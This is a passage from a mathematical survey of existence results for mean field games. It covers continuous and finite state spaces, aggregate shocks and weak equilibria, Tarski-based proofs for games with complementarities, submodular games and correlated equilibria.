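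2. Because drift and volatility are bounded, $\mathbb{E}|X_t-X_s|^4 \le C|t-s|^2$ for a constant $C$ that works for all populations. The distributions of paths are therefore tight.
3. The feasible set varies continuously with $\mu$, so limits of optimal distributions are optimal and the graph is closed.
4. The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives a relaxed equilibrium.

Lacker then obtains the general case by approximation. The gap between $p'$ and $p$ matters here, as the gap between $q$ and $p$ does in the moment norm for the quality ladder. Suppose that players start with an average state of 1, choose their drift at cost $\alpha^2/2$ until $T = 1$, and then pay $(X_1 - 2m)^2/2$, where $m$ is the average final state. If players best respond to a conjectured $m$, their actual average $\bar x$ satisfies $\bar x = 1 + (2m - \bar x)$, so $\bar x = m + 1/2$ and no equilibrium exists. In this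 example $p = p' = 2$. If the final cost is instead $|X_1 - 2m|$, no player wants a drift above 1, so the average cannot exceed 2, and the theorem applies with $p = 1$ and $p' = 2$.

If $K$ is convex, a relaxed equilibrium yields one in which the action depends only on the date and the current state. We first replace $q_t$ by its conditional average given $X_t$. A theorem of Brunick and Shreve provides a process with this averaged control that has the same distribution as the old one at every date, although the distribution of whole paths may change. The expected payoff and the population path therefore stay the same. Because $K$ is convex, we can then choose a single action $\hat\alpha(t,x)$ for each date and state without lowering the payoff. This control is optimal even among strategies that use the player's whole history. If the noise is degenerate, the state need not be a Markov process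 under this control, because the equation for $X$ may then have several solutions.

### Finitely many states

Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, consider finitely many states and actions. A player in state $i$ who takes action $a$ moves to state $j$ at rate $Q_{ija}(m)$, where $m$ is the population distribution, and $Q_{iia}$ is minus her total rate of leaving. If everyone uses the randomised strategy $\pi$, the population follows

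$$\dot m_j(t) = \sum_{i,a} m_i(t)\,Q_{ija}(m(t))\,\pi_{ia}(t).$$

Doncel and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists over a finite horizon, or over an infinite horizon with discounting, if the rates are Lipschitz and the costs are continuous in $m$.

They do not look for a fixed point among strategies because the set of best responses may not be convex. As in the earlier example of going left or right, two optimal strategies can differ in states that only one of them reaches. Convexity is the only condition that can fail, since the cost is continuous in both the player's strategy and the population's, so the best-response correspondence has a closed graph. The set of best responses is convex if every state is occupied at date 0. If players leave a state at rate at most $\Lambda$, its mass at date $t$ is at least $e^{-\Lambda t}$ times its initial mass, so an optimal strategy must choose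 best actions in every state at almost every date.

The general proof uses the map that sends a population path $m$ to the set of paths $x$ that a player's distribution can follow under an optimal response to $m$. Because rates are bounded, these paths are all Lipschitz in time with the same constant, so they lie in a compact set by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. To show that the set of optimal paths is convex, let $z_{ia}(t) = x_i(t)\,\pi_{ia}(t)$. The constraints and the cost are linear in $(x,z)$, so weighted averages of optimal pairs are optimal.

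Continuous rates are enough for this existence argument, even if they are not Lipschitz. The map holds $m$ fixed while it computes $x$, and for fixed $m$ the equation for $x$ is linear and has exactly one solution. But without the Lipschitz assumption, a strategy may not determine the population path. For example, if healthy people catch a disease at rate $\sqrt{i}$, where $i$ is the infected share, and $i$ starts at 0, it can either stay at 0 or grow.

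An equilibrium may not exist if costs are discontinuous. In an example of Doncel and colleagues, everyone starts in state 1, action $b$ moves a player to state 2 at rate 1, and action $a$ does nothing. Action $a$ costs 0, and action $b$ costs $-1$ while at most half of the players are in state 2 and $+1$ afterwards. Everyone plays $b$ until the share in state 2 reaches $1/2$, at date $\ln 2$. If they then stop, the share stays at $1/2$ and $b$ is still better, but if they continue, the share exceeds $1/2$ and $b$ is worse, so no equilibrium exists.

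Doncel and colleagues also ask whether equilibria of games with $N$ players converge to mean field equilibria, and give a prisoner's dilemma in which they do not.

### Stationary equilibria and interaction through actions

*Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* proves that the same assumptions guarantee a stationary equilibrium. The printed proof uses a map that maximises a player's payoff jointly over strategies and stationary distributions, which solves the long-run average problem, not the discounted one. Suppose working in state 1 costs 0.8 per unit of time and leads to state 2 at rate 1, while state 2 pays 1 per unit of time and players fall back at rate 1. Always working yields an average payoff of $(1-0.8)/2 = 0.1$, so the map selects equal shares in both states. But with discount rate $\beta = 0.5$, reaching state 2 is worth $1/(1+\beta) \approx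 0.67$ to a player who will not work again. This is less than 0.8, so nobody works and everyone ends up in state 1.

The theorem is nevertheless correct. The paper shows that, for each $m$, a stationary strategy is optimal exactly when it uses only actions from the set $O_i(m)$ of optimal actions in each state $i$. We can therefore map $m$ to the set of invariant distributions of the optimal stationary strategies, with rates fixed at $m$. This set is nonempty, and the substitution $z_{ia} = x_i\pi_{ia}$ shows that it is convex. The map has a closed graph because the value function is continuous in $m$, so Kakutani's theorem applies.

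Uniformisation connects the result to discrete time. Each player gets opportunities to move at random times with rate $\Lambda$, which is at least as high as every rate of leaving a state. At each opportunity she moves from $i$ to $j$ with probability $Q_{ija}/\Lambda$ and otherwise stays. This gives a discrete-time game with discount factor $\Lambda/(\Lambda+\beta)$, payoffs divided by $\Lambda+\beta$, and the same stationary equilibria as the continuous-time game.

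Existence is harder to prove in continuous time when players interact through their actions, because the distribution of actions can jump from one moment to the next and the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem does not apply to its path. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Extended Finite State Mean Field Games*, Carmona and Wang (2018) obtain a compact set by representing this path as a measure on dates and distributions, just as a relaxed control represents a path of actions. For the states they use a change of measure. The reference process jumps between any two states at rate 1, and since actual rates lie between two positive constants, all controlled distributions have densities relative to it with bounded second moments. Schauder's theorem gives an equilibrium if rates and costs are Lipschitz and the best action is unique, varies in a Lipschitz way and does not depend on the other players' actions. If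 the model forbids some jumps, the reference process can omit them.

### Countably many states

On the integers, bounded rates still limit how quickly the population moves, but the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem also needs a compact set of distributions at each date. As in discrete time, a weight function $w \ge 1$ that grows without bound provides one, if the initial average weight is finite and

$$\sum_j Q_{ija}(m)\,w(j) \le C\,w(i) \quad \text{for all } i, a \text{ and } m.$$

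The average weight at date $t$ is then at most $e^{Ct}$ times its initial value. Here $e^C$ corresponds to the growth factor $\alpha$ of Saldi and colleagues, and if costs grow like a multiple of $w$, their condition $\alpha\beta < 1$ becomes $C < \beta$, where $\beta$ is now the discount rate. The fixed-point argument of Doncel and colleagues carries over if rates and costs are of smaller order than $w$, so that high states contribute little to flows and costs. For example, suppose the state $i$ goes up at rate $ai$, with $a \in [0,1]$, and down at rate $i$. With $w(i) = 1+i^2$, the sum is at most $2i \le w(i)$, so $C = 1$, and the rates grow more slowly than $w$.

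Without such a condition, a player can leave the state space in finite time. If she starts at 1 and moves from $i$ to $i+1$ at rate $i^2$, the expected time to pass every integer is $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots \approx 1.64$. This cannot happen in discrete time, where the kernel always gives a probability distribution over states for the next period.

The change of measure can replace the weight function if rates stay close to those of a reference chain that does not explode. With reference rates $q^0_{ij}$, the second moment of the density is at most

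$$\exp\left(T\,\sup_i\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{(q_{ij}-q^0_{ij})^2}{q^0_{ij}}\right),$$

where the supremum also covers all actions and populations. If players move up and down one level at rates between 0 and 2, reference rates of 1 give a bound of $e^{2T}$, and one tight reference distribution controls all the others. If rates are proportional to the state, as in the example with $ai$ and $i$, the supremum is infinite and the weight function is needed.

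For a stationary equilibrium, the weight must fall on average in high states:

$$\sum_j Q_{ija}(m)\,w(j) \le -\varepsilon\,w(i) + b, \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

If rates are at most $\Lambda$, uniformisation turns the continuous-time drift condition into the discrete-time one, with $\lambda = 1-\varepsilon/\Lambda$ and constant $b/\Lambda$. The earlier proof then gives a stationary equilibrium with average weight at most $b/\varepsilon$.

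### How the demands compare

| Theorem | Transitions | Best action | Source of compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saldi and colleagues, discrete time | weakly continuous kernel | need not be unique | bounded average weight at each date |
| Carmona and Lacker | invertible noise, not controlled, bounded $\sigma^{-1}b$ | convex set of maximisers | densities |
| Lacker | Lipschitz in the state, noise may vanish or be controlled | need not be unique, $K$ convex for ordinary controls | moments and slow movement |
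| Doncel and colleagues | Lipschitz rates | need not be unique | bounded rates |
| Carmona and Wang | Lipschitz rates between positive bounds | unique | densities |

Lacker's theorem is the closest counterpart of the discrete-time theorem for unbounded spaces. It also requires Lipschitz coefficients, because the state process has to be constructed from its drift and volatility, whereas a discrete-time model starts with the kernel. In continuous time, however, an ordinary control can replace a randomised one in more cases. With discrete dates, an equal mixture of moving to $-1$ and moving to $1$ differs from staying at 0 because it spreads players out. Over a very short interval, switching rapidly between two drifts has the same effect on the state as their average, so only the payoff can make a player prefer the mixture.

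## Shocks that hit the whole population

So far the players' shocks have been private, so they averaged out and the population path was not random. A recession or a jump in the price of oil affects all firms at once and does not average out. The population distribution is then random, and a player needs to know the current distribution to choose her best action.

The capacity model with price $13-m$ and discount factor 0.8 shows the difference. Next period's capacity is still $x/2 + a + z$, but now every firm receives the same $z$, which is 0 or 2 with probability $1/2$ each. Differences between firms halve every period, so suppose that all firms have the same capacity $m$. There is an equilibrium in which each invests

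$$a(m) = 4 - 0.236\,(m-10),$$

and next period's capacity $m'$ is $10 + 0.264\,(m-10)$ plus or minus 1. To check this, let a unit of capacity be worth $\alpha(m) = 5 - 1.118\,(m-10)$. This solves $\alpha(m) = 13 - m + 0.4\,\mathbb{E}\,\alpha(m')$, and the best investment is $0.8\,\mathbb{E}\,\alpha(m')$. With private shocks, firms spread out over $[8,12]$ and their average stayed at 10. With the common shock they stay together, but their capacity keeps moving between 8.64 and 11.36, and no stationary equilibrium exists.

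If all firms start at 10, their capacity is 9 or 11 after one shock and 8.74, 9.26, 10.74 or 11.26 after two. No two shock histories lead to the same capacity, so after $T$ shocks there are $2^T$ possible populations, which is 1,024 for $T = 10$ and over a million for $T = 20$. Without aggregate shocks, an equilibrium along a path has one distribution per date. With them, we need $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^T = 2^{T+1}-2$ distributions, and we cannot solve for them one by one, because players at each point in the tree of shock histories care about all the points that may follow. In the example, a single formula covers the whole tree, but a general proof has to treat the map from shock histories to distributions as the unknown.

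### Countably many shock values

Bergin and Bernhardt's *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty* (1989, published in 1992) separates aggregate risk from individual risk. An aggregate shock $\theta_t$ may affect everyone's payoffs and transitions, and given the history $\theta^t = (\theta_1,\dots,\theta_t)$ the players' remaining risks average out. Without this separation, even simple comparisons become unclear. For example, a firm that draws a better technology may have to conclude that its rivals probably drew one too, so learning that its own costs are lower can reduce its expected profits.

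The unknown is now a state-action distribution $\tau_t(\theta^t)$ for every date and history. Consistency requires that the states at date $t+1$ have the distribution

$$\int p(B \mid x,a,\tau_t(\theta^t),\theta^t)\;\tau_t(dx,da;\theta^t),$$

whatever the new shock $\theta_{t+1}$ turns out to be. Players see $\theta_{t+1}$ before they act, so their actions can depend on it.

If the shock takes countably many values, there are countably many finite histories, and the argument of Jovanovic and Rosenthal works on the tree of histories as it did along a single path. With compact state and action sets, the unknown again lies in a countable product of compact convex sets, with one factor for each history instead of one for each date. The future value in the Bellman equation is an average over the next shock. Because payoffs are bounded, unlikely shocks contribute little to this average, so the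 value functions still converge at every history. The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem then gives an equilibrium.

### What players need to remember

In this equilibrium, behaviour may depend on the entire shock history. In *Anonymous Sequential Games: Existence and Characterization of Equilibria*, Bergin and Bernhardt (1995) study when a few current variables are enough to determine behaviour. They assume that payoffs and transitions do not depend on the date and that the shock is a Markov process. Even then, they need the current population $\mu$, the current shock $\theta$, and the function $v$ that gives each player's expected payoff from now on as a function of her state.

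The reason is that several equilibria may start from the same $(\mu,\theta)$. Suppose that from tomorrow on everyone earns 1 per period if all choose left and 2 if all choose right. Players may coordinate on left after one shock history and on right after another, although the population and the shock are the same. Their earlier choices may have been optimal only because they expected this difference, which $v$ records.

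Bergin and Bernhardt prove that for every equilibrium there is one with the same initial payoffs in which behaviour depends only on $(\mu,v,\theta)$. For each triple that can occur, they select one equilibrium that gives the payoffs $v$. Players follow it for one period. Its continuation payoffs, the new population and the new shock form the next triple, and players switch to the equilibrium selected for that triple. The switch doesn't change the payoffs they expected, so their incentives stay the same. Bergin and Bernhardt acknowledge that this larger state makes behaviour hard to determine. Even listing the possible triples requires knowing which payoffs equilibria can give.

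### Shocks with a continuous distribution

Demand and inflation shocks are more natural as continuous variables, but compactness can then fail. Let $\theta$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let the $n$-th distribution put all players in the state, 0 or 1, given by the $n$-th binary digit of $\theta$. Like the strategies that chose binary digits, this sequence of random distributions has no subsequence that converges at almost every $\theta$.

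We can restore compactness by asking only that averages over shocks converge, that is

$$\int\!\!\int f(x)\,g(\theta)\,\mu_n(dx;\theta)\,d\theta \;\to\; \int\!\!\int f(x)\,g(\theta)\,\mu(dx;\theta)\,d\theta$$

for continuous $f$ and integrable $g$. The digit sequence then converges to a population that is split equally between the two states for every $\theta$. But payoffs need not converge. If $s$ is the share of players in state 1 and the payoff is $s(1-s)$, players receive 0 for every $n$ and every $\theta$, and $1/4$ in the limit.

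Bergin and Bernhardt use this notion of convergence in their 1995 theorem for general shock spaces. They assume that whenever $\tau_n \to \tau$ in this sense,

$$\int \sup_{x,a}\big|\,r(x,a,\tau_n(\theta),\theta) - r(x,a,\tau(\theta),\theta)\big|\,d\theta \to 0,$$

and they make a similar assumption about transitions. They call this the natural generalisation of weak continuity, and for countably many shocks it is. For a continuous shock, however, it rules out interaction between players. Take any two state-action distributions $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$, and let $\tau_n(\theta)$ be one or the other depending on the $n$-th digit of $\theta$. The limit is their average $\bar\tau$. For fixed $x$ and $a$, the integral of the absolute difference tends to

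$$\tfrac12\int|r(\tau^1)-r(\bar\tau)|\,d\theta + \tfrac12\int|r(\tau^2)-r(\bar\tau)|\,d\theta.$$

This is zero only if $\tau^1$, $\bar\tau$ and $\tau^2$ all give the same payoff for almost every $\theta$. Since $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$ were arbitrary, payoffs cannot depend on the population. The assumption fails in Bergin and Bernhardt's own example, where demand is uniform on an interval and a firm's profit depends on what the others supply.

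Their theorem with the smallest state, in which behaviour depends on $\mu$ alone, has the same difficulty. It drops the explicit shock and assumes that next period's population has a bounded density with respect to a fixed measure $\psi$ on the set of distributions. In the capacity example, the next population is one of two points, which move as $m$ moves, so no such $\psi$ exists. If $\psi$ has no atoms, the digit argument applies again, with the current population in the role of $\theta$, so other players' current actions can influence neither payoffs nor the next population.

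### Weak equilibria

We can also take the limit in the digit example using the joint distribution of $\theta$ and the population. This distribution converges to one in which $\theta$ is uniform and, independently of $\theta$, all players are in state 0 or all are in state 1 with equal probability. The payoff $s(1-s)$ is 0 in this limit too, so continuity is no longer a problem, but the population is no longer a function of the shock.

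Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games with common noise*, accept this price in continuous time. Player states follow

$$dX_t = b\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t + \sigma_0\,dB_t,$$

where $W$ is private to each player and the Brownian motion $B$ is common to all. Actions affect only the drift. In a strong equilibrium, the population is the conditional distribution of a player's path given $B$. A weak equilibrium requires only

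$$\mu = \text{Law}(X \mid B,\mu),$$

so $\mu$ may contain randomness that does not come from $B$. Players observe $\mu$ as it evolves, and neither it nor their own randomisation may reveal anything about future movements of $B$.

For example, suppose a game without aggregate shocks has two equilibrium paths that separate immediately. If a public coin toss selects one of them, the result is a weak equilibrium.

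The existence proof goes back to a finite tree.

1. Divide the time interval into $2^n$ steps and the possible increments of $B$ into $n$ cells, and let the population depend only on the cells into which the increments fall. This gives $n^{2^n}$ histories, which is 6,561 for $n = 3$ and 4.3 billion for $n = 4$.
2. For each history $S$, the conditional distribution is $P(X \in \cdot,\, B \in S)/P(B \in S)$, which varies continuously because the denominator is a fixed positive number. Conditioning on $B$ itself is not continuous. In the digit example, the digit is known once we know $\theta$, but in the limit it is a fair coin. If we know only that $\theta$ lies between $1/4$ and $1/2$, the digit is a fair coin for every $n \ge 3$, as it is in the limit.
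3. With bounded coefficients, compact action sets and relaxed controls, the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives an equilibrium of the discretised game.
4. As $n$ grows, the joint distributions of noise, population, control and state are tight. In any limit, $\mu$ is the conditional distribution given $B$ and $\mu$.
5. To show that the limit is optimal, approximate any rival control by controls that respond continuously to the population. In the discretised games these controls do no better than the equilibrium, and the inequality survives in the limit.

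Truncation then extends the result to unbounded coefficients, assuming the same gap between the growth exponents of payoffs and action costs as in Lacker's theorem.

Some games have only weak equilibria. Suppose that effort costs $a^2/2$ and brings no benefit, so nobody makes any, and that the average state follows $dm = \sigma_0(m)\,dB$. If $\sigma_0$ is the sign of $m$ and $m$ starts at 0, then for any solution $m$, $-m$ is also a solution with the same $B$. The noise determines the size of $m$ but not its sign, so something else must determine the sign. The theorem does not cover this example because $\sigma_0$ is discontinuous, but Carmona and colleagues point to equations of Barlow's that also have only weak solutions, in which $\sigma_0$ is continuous and stays between two positive bounds. The difficulty comes from the equation for the population, since the best choice of effort in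 this game is always zero.

The extra randomness also appears in games with finitely many players. *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (Lacker and Le Flem, 2021) proves that limits of approximate equilibria of $n$-player games are weak equilibria. Conversely, every weak equilibrium is such a limit if the players' strategies may also depend on an additional common signal.

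### Uniqueness removes the extra randomness

Carmona and colleagues adapt Yamada and Watanabe's argument for stochastic differential equations to show that a weak equilibrium is strong if any two equilibrium populations with the same noise coincide. From a weak equilibrium, they draw two populations $\mu^1$ and $\mu^2$ for the same noise $B$, independently of each other given $B$. By assumption $\mu^1 = \mu^2$, so $\mu^1$ is independent of itself given $B$. This is possible only if $B$ determines $\mu^1$, which makes the equilibrium strong.

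They prove this kind of uniqueness when the population does not affect drift or volatility, the running payoff is a sum of one term in the action and one in the population, the optimal control is unique and payoffs are monotone in the sense of Lasry and Lions. For the final payoff $g$, the last condition means

$$\int \big[g(x,\mu)-g(x,\nu)\big]\,(\mu-\nu)(dx) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } \mu, \nu.$$

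The monotonicity condition holds, for example, when players dislike crowds through $g(x,\mu) = -\int e^{-(x-y)^2}\mu(dy)$. If there were two different equilibrium populations, a player in either equilibrium could copy the behaviour of players in the other, since her state equation is the same in both. She would gain in neither equilibrium and strictly lose in at least one. Adding the two comparisons cancels everything except the population terms, whose sum would have to be positive, contradicting monotonicity.

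Two other papers prove that equilibria with common noise exist without using a compact set of random distributions. *Wellposedness of Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2014) applies Banach's theorem over a short time interval and then extends the solution to any finite horizon, under a weaker monotonicity condition. *Translation invariant mean field games with common noise* (2014) constructs a strong equilibrium by solving the game without the common noise $B$ and then shifting the whole population by $\sigma_0B_t$. This works if the common noise moves all players by the same amount, and payoffs and private movements depend only on players' relative positions.

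### Games between large teams

In *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2025), a few planners can move the population distribution, which nobody can do in a mean field equilibrium. There are $m$ teams, each with infinitely many members who follow their planner's instructions, and each planner minimises her own team's average discounted cost. One aggregate shock hits every team, and each team also has a shock of its own. Planners may randomise over instructions, and each member then draws her own action.

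Because a planner controls the distribution of her team's states, we can treat the list $(\mu^1,\dots,\mu^m)$ of these distributions as the state of an ordinary game with $m$ players. With two teams and two locations, this state is a point in the unit square. A planner's action is a state-action distribution whose state marginal is her team's current distribution. If the individual state and action spaces are compact, so are the spaces of distributions. The shocks make the transitions of this game random, so we don't need to look for a fixed point among random populations. Lambrecht and Laurière prove that the game with planners is equivalent to the original one, and they obtain a stationary equilibrium from a theorem of Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau on Markov games, in which players observe a state that their actions influence.

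The difficulty is now to prove that the Markov game has an equilibrium. Lambrecht and Laurière remark that, even for standard Markov games on compact spaces, the known conditions for equilibrium are very restrictive. These conditions typically require the distribution of the next state to vary smoothly with the actions, often through a density with respect to a fixed measure. Private shocks cannot provide this smoothness because they average out within a team, so it has to come from aggregate or team shocks. Without those, the planners' instructions would determine the next state exactly.

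## When payoffs or transitions jump

Every proof so far has assumed that payoffs and transitions are continuous in the population distribution. A tax that starts at a threshold, or a network that works only above a minimum size, breaks this assumption. Two games that differ only in a sign show what can happen without continuity.

In both games, a player's next state is the action she chooses, 0 or 1, and the payoff in state 0 is zero. Let $s$ be the share of players in state 1.

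- In the *crowding game*, state 1 pays $+1$ if $s < 1/2$ and $-1$ if $s \ge 1/2$.
- In the *joining game*, state 1 pays $-1$ if $s < 1/2$ and $+1$ if $s \ge 1/2$.

The crowding game has no equilibrium. If players expect $s < 1/2$ next period, they all choose 1, and then $s = 1$. If they expect $s \ge 1/2$, they all choose 0, and then $s = 0$. Randomising does not help, because the payoff in state 1 is never exactly 0, so no player is ever indifferent. The same argument works at each date, so there is no equilibrium path either. The one-period map equals 1 below $1/2$ and 0 from $1/2$ on, so its graph is not closed at $1/2$. The game satisfies the monotonicity condition of Lasry and Lions, since the payoff in state 1 never rises when more players are in it, but that condition helps with uniqueness, not existence.

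In the joining game, "all in 0" and "all in 1" are both equilibria, although the payoff jumps at the same point. The difference is that this game's one-period map jumps upwards.

### Tarski's theorem

A complete lattice is a partially ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Tarski proved in 1955 that an increasing function $T$ from a nonempty complete lattice into itself has a fixed point, and that its fixed points also form a complete lattice. The theorem does not require continuity or convexity. The proof that a fixed point exists is short and starts from the least upper bound $u$ of the set $D$ of all $x$ with $x \le T(x)$.

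1. If $x \in D$, then $x \le T(x) \le T(u)$. So $T(u)$ is an upper bound of $D$, and $u \le T(u)$.
2. Applying $T$ gives $T(u) \le T(T(u))$, so $T(u) \in D$ and $T(u) \le u$.

Hence $T(u) = u$. Every fixed point belongs to $D$, so $u$ is the largest one.

For distributions on a compact subset of the real line, the natural order is the dominance order from the uniqueness theorem of Light and Weintraub. Two distributions have a least upper bound, whose distribution function is the smaller of their two distribution functions at each point. If one population has half its players at 0 and half at 3, and another has everyone at 2, the least upper bound has half at 2 and half at 3.

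### Games with complementarities

Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, give conditions under which higher populations lead players to choose higher actions. States and actions lie in compact subsets of the real line. A function has increasing differences in $y$ and $z$ if raising $y$ adds more when $z$ is higher. The conditions are:

- The payoff is bounded and continuous in the action, and does not fall as the state rises. It has increasing differences in $x$ and $a$, and in $(x,a)$ and $\mu$.
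- The expected value of every increasing function of the next state has the same two kinds of increasing differences. It also rises with $x$, $a$ and $\mu$, and the kernel is weakly continuous in $a$.
- Higher states make higher actions available, and the best one-period payoff does not fall with the state.
- Given $x$, $a$ and $\mu$, the next state takes countably many values.

Nothing here requires continuity in $\mu$. The joining game violates the first condition because the payoff in state 1 is sometimes lower than in state 0. But we can add 1 to the payoff in state 1 and subtract $\beta$ from the previous period's payoff for choosing action 1. These changes cancel in every decision, and the rewritten game satisfies all the conditions.

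Value iteration shows that $V$ increases in $x$ and has increasing differences in $x$ and $\mu$. The largest best action $\bar g(x,\mu)$ therefore increases in both arguments. Let $S(\mu)$ be next period's distribution when everyone uses $\bar g(\cdot,\mu)$. If we replace $\mu$ by a distribution that dominates it, players start higher, choose higher actions and face a kernel that moves them higher, so $S$ is increasing. Tarski's theorem then gives a fixed point of $S$, which is a stationary equilibrium. Adlakha and Johari apply the theorem to the long-run map instead.

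They also show that there is a largest and a smallest equilibrium among those whose strategies increase with the state. This restriction is unnecessary, as the one-period map shows. In any equilibrium $(g,\mu)$ we have $g(x) \le \bar g(x,\mu)$, so $S(\mu)$ dominates $\mu$. By Tarski's proof, the largest fixed point of $S$ also dominates $\mu$. The same argument with the smallest best actions gives the smallest equilibrium.

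**Computation.** If all players start in the lowest state and in each period choose their smallest best action as if the current distribution would last forever, the distribution shifts upward from period to period and converges. The same method, repeated substitution, could cycle in the capacity game because firms invest less when their rivals are larger.

If payoffs and transitions are jointly continuous, the limit of the iteration is the smallest equilibrium. If they jump, the limit may not be an equilibrium. Suppose players have no choices, and each moves to state 1 with probability $1/4 + s/2$ if $s < 1/2$ and $0.9$ otherwise, where $s$ is the share of players in state 1. Starting from 0, the shares are 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, with limit $1/2$. But from $1/2$ the share jumps to 0.9, which is the only equilibrium. Restarting the iteration at $1/2$ reaches this equilibrium.

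Suppose that a parameter $\theta$ raises the gain from higher states, actions and populations, and makes higher next states more likely. Then $S$ rises with $\theta$, the set $D$ in Tarski's proof grows, and the largest equilibrium rises. The smallest equilibrium also rises, but equilibria in between can move the other way. For example, if state 1 gives a payoff of $s - c$, the shares 0, $c$ and 1 are all equilibria for $c$ between 0 and 1. A subsidy that lowers $c$ from 0.5 to 0.4 also lowers the middle share from 0.5 to 0.4.

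Adlakha and Johari illustrate the result with computer security. A player avoids a breach with probability $(1-p(x))(1-\eta)$, where $p(x)$ is the risk from her own machine and $\eta$ is the average risk from the others. Because the two factors multiply, protecting her machine is worth more when the others protect theirs. In their simulation, raising the unit cost of protection from 0.005 to 0.05 shifted the whole distribution towards lower security.

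The next state in this example is $x + a$ plus noise, so we need a change of variables. The condition requires the expected value of $u(x+a+z)$ to have increasing differences in $x$ and $a$ for every increasing $u$, but this holds only if $u$ is convex. If the payoff is separable in $x$ and $a$, we can let the player choose the target $h = x + a$ instead, and the kernel then depends only on $h$. The cost of reaching the target is $c(h-x)$. If $c$ is convex, raising the target by a given amount adds less cost when the state is higher.

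### States with several dimensions

In two dimensions, distributions ordered by dominance no longer form a lattice. Let one population have half its players at $(0,0)$ and half at $(1,1)$, and another have half at $(1,0)$ and half at $(0,1)$. Two distributions that dominate both populations are half at $(1,1)$ and half at $(1,0)$, and half at $(1,1)$ and half at $(0,1)$. A least upper bound would have to lie below each of these two, so it would have at most half its mass where the first coordinate is 1 and at most half where the second is 1. It would also need half its mass at $(1,1)$ to dominate the first population, and none at $(0,0)$ to dominate the second. But the half at $(1,1)$ already reaches both limits, so the other half would have to be at $(0,0)$.

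Adlakha and Johari therefore assume continuity again, and also that the action set is the same in every state. The iteration from the lowest state then still converges to an equilibrium, but the theorem no longer covers jumps. Continuity in the population is unnecessary when the states form a finite grid. An increasing map from a partially ordered set to itself has a fixed point, even if the set is not a lattice, as long as the set has a smallest element and every totally ordered subset has a least upper bound. Distributions on a finite grid meet these conditions in any number of dimensions, so an equilibrium exists.

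### Submodular mean field games

*Submodular Mean Field Games* (Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to continuous time and avoids the problem by keeping the state one-dimensional. The population affects players only through the costs they minimise. The running and final costs $\phi(x,\mu)$ must be submodular: for $\bar x \ge x$, the extra cost of the higher state, $\phi(\bar x,\mu) - \phi(x,\mu)$, must not rise when we replace $\mu$ by a distribution that dominates it, meaning that the other players' states tend to be higher.

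To see that best responses increase, let $X$ be the optimal path against $\mu$, and $\bar X$ the optimal path against a higher $\bar\mu$, with the same noise. In one dimension two continuous paths can only change order by meeting. A player can therefore follow the upper path $X \vee \bar X$, or the lower path $X \wedge \bar X$, by switching between the two controls when they meet. Writing $J$ for the total expected cost, we get

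$$J(X\vee\bar X,\bar\mu) - J(\bar X,\bar\mu) = J(X,\bar\mu) - J(X\wedge\bar X,\bar\mu) \le J(X,\mu) - J(X\wedge\bar X,\mu) \le 0.$$

So the upper path $X \vee \bar X$ is optimal against $\bar\mu$. Since the theorem assumes that optimal paths are unique, $\bar X = X \vee \bar X \ge X$.

Tarski's theorem also needs a lattice with a top and a bottom, which the distributions on the whole real line do not have. Dianetti and colleagues assume that the players' optimal states are tight, uniformly over all populations, which gives a lowest and a highest distribution. Without this assumption, there may be no equilibrium even when best responses increase with $m$, as in the continuous-time game with final cost $(X_1 - 2m)^2/2$. If we cap the drift at $K$ and remove the noise in this game, everyone who starts at 1 moves at full speed and ends at $1 + K$.

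Their example with a jump has the final cost $(X_T - k)^2$, where the target $k$ is 1 if the average final state is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The running cost is $\alpha^2/2$, where $\alpha$ is the drift a player chooses from a bounded set. Take $T = 1$, no noise, drifts in $[-1,1]$ and all players starting at $-0.2$. Players end at about $-0.07$ if the target is 0 and at $0.6$ if it is 1. Each final state gives the target that led to it, so both are equilibria. If we swap the two targets, each final state gives the other target, so no equilibrium exists.

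The order also helps with aggregate shocks. In the previous section, populations that depended on the shock could lose this dependence in the limit, and strong equilibria came from uniqueness or special structure. But an increasing sequence of processes converges for almost every realisation of the shock, so its limit still depends on the shock alone. For players who interact through the average state given the common noise, Dianetti and colleagues show that strong equilibria exist and form a complete lattice, even when there are several. *Strong solutions to submodular mean field games with common noise* (2022) computes the lowest one by iterating upwards from the bottom of the lattice.

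The later paper *A Unifying Framework for Submodular Mean Field Games* (Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues, 2022) does not require a unique best response and works with the smallest and largest ones instead. One example is a two-state game whose final cost may jump as the population share changes, and the joining game with a single final payoff is a special case of it. The framework also covers games where players choose only when to stop a process, which may have several dimensions. The earlier or later of two stopping rules is again a stopping rule, so strategies can be ordered by time.

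### No equilibrium even with a coordinator

When players cannot settle on an equilibrium by themselves, a coordinator may be able to help. In *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (Muller, Elie and colleagues, 2022), the coordinator draws a distribution of strategies at random and privately recommends to each player a strategy drawn from it. Players know the probabilities of the possible distributions, but not which one was drawn. The scheme is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player gains by changing her strategy after seeing her recommendation. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player gains on average by committing to a fixed strategy before seeing it. Every mean field equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

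Correlated recommendations can create an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors by Muller and colleagues, the usual payoffs of 1, 0 and $-1$ apply if everyone else makes the same choice. Otherwise rock pays 1, paper $-1$ and scissors $-3$. No strategy is an equilibrium, because players would switch to rock if choices differ and to the winning reply if they don't. Suppose the coordinator recommends paper to everyone half the time, and otherwise recommends paper to half of the players and rock to the rest. A player told "rock" knows that choices differ, so rock is her best choice. A player told "paper" gives probability $2/3$ to everyone playing paper. All three choices then earn her $-1/3$ on average, so she has no reason to switch.

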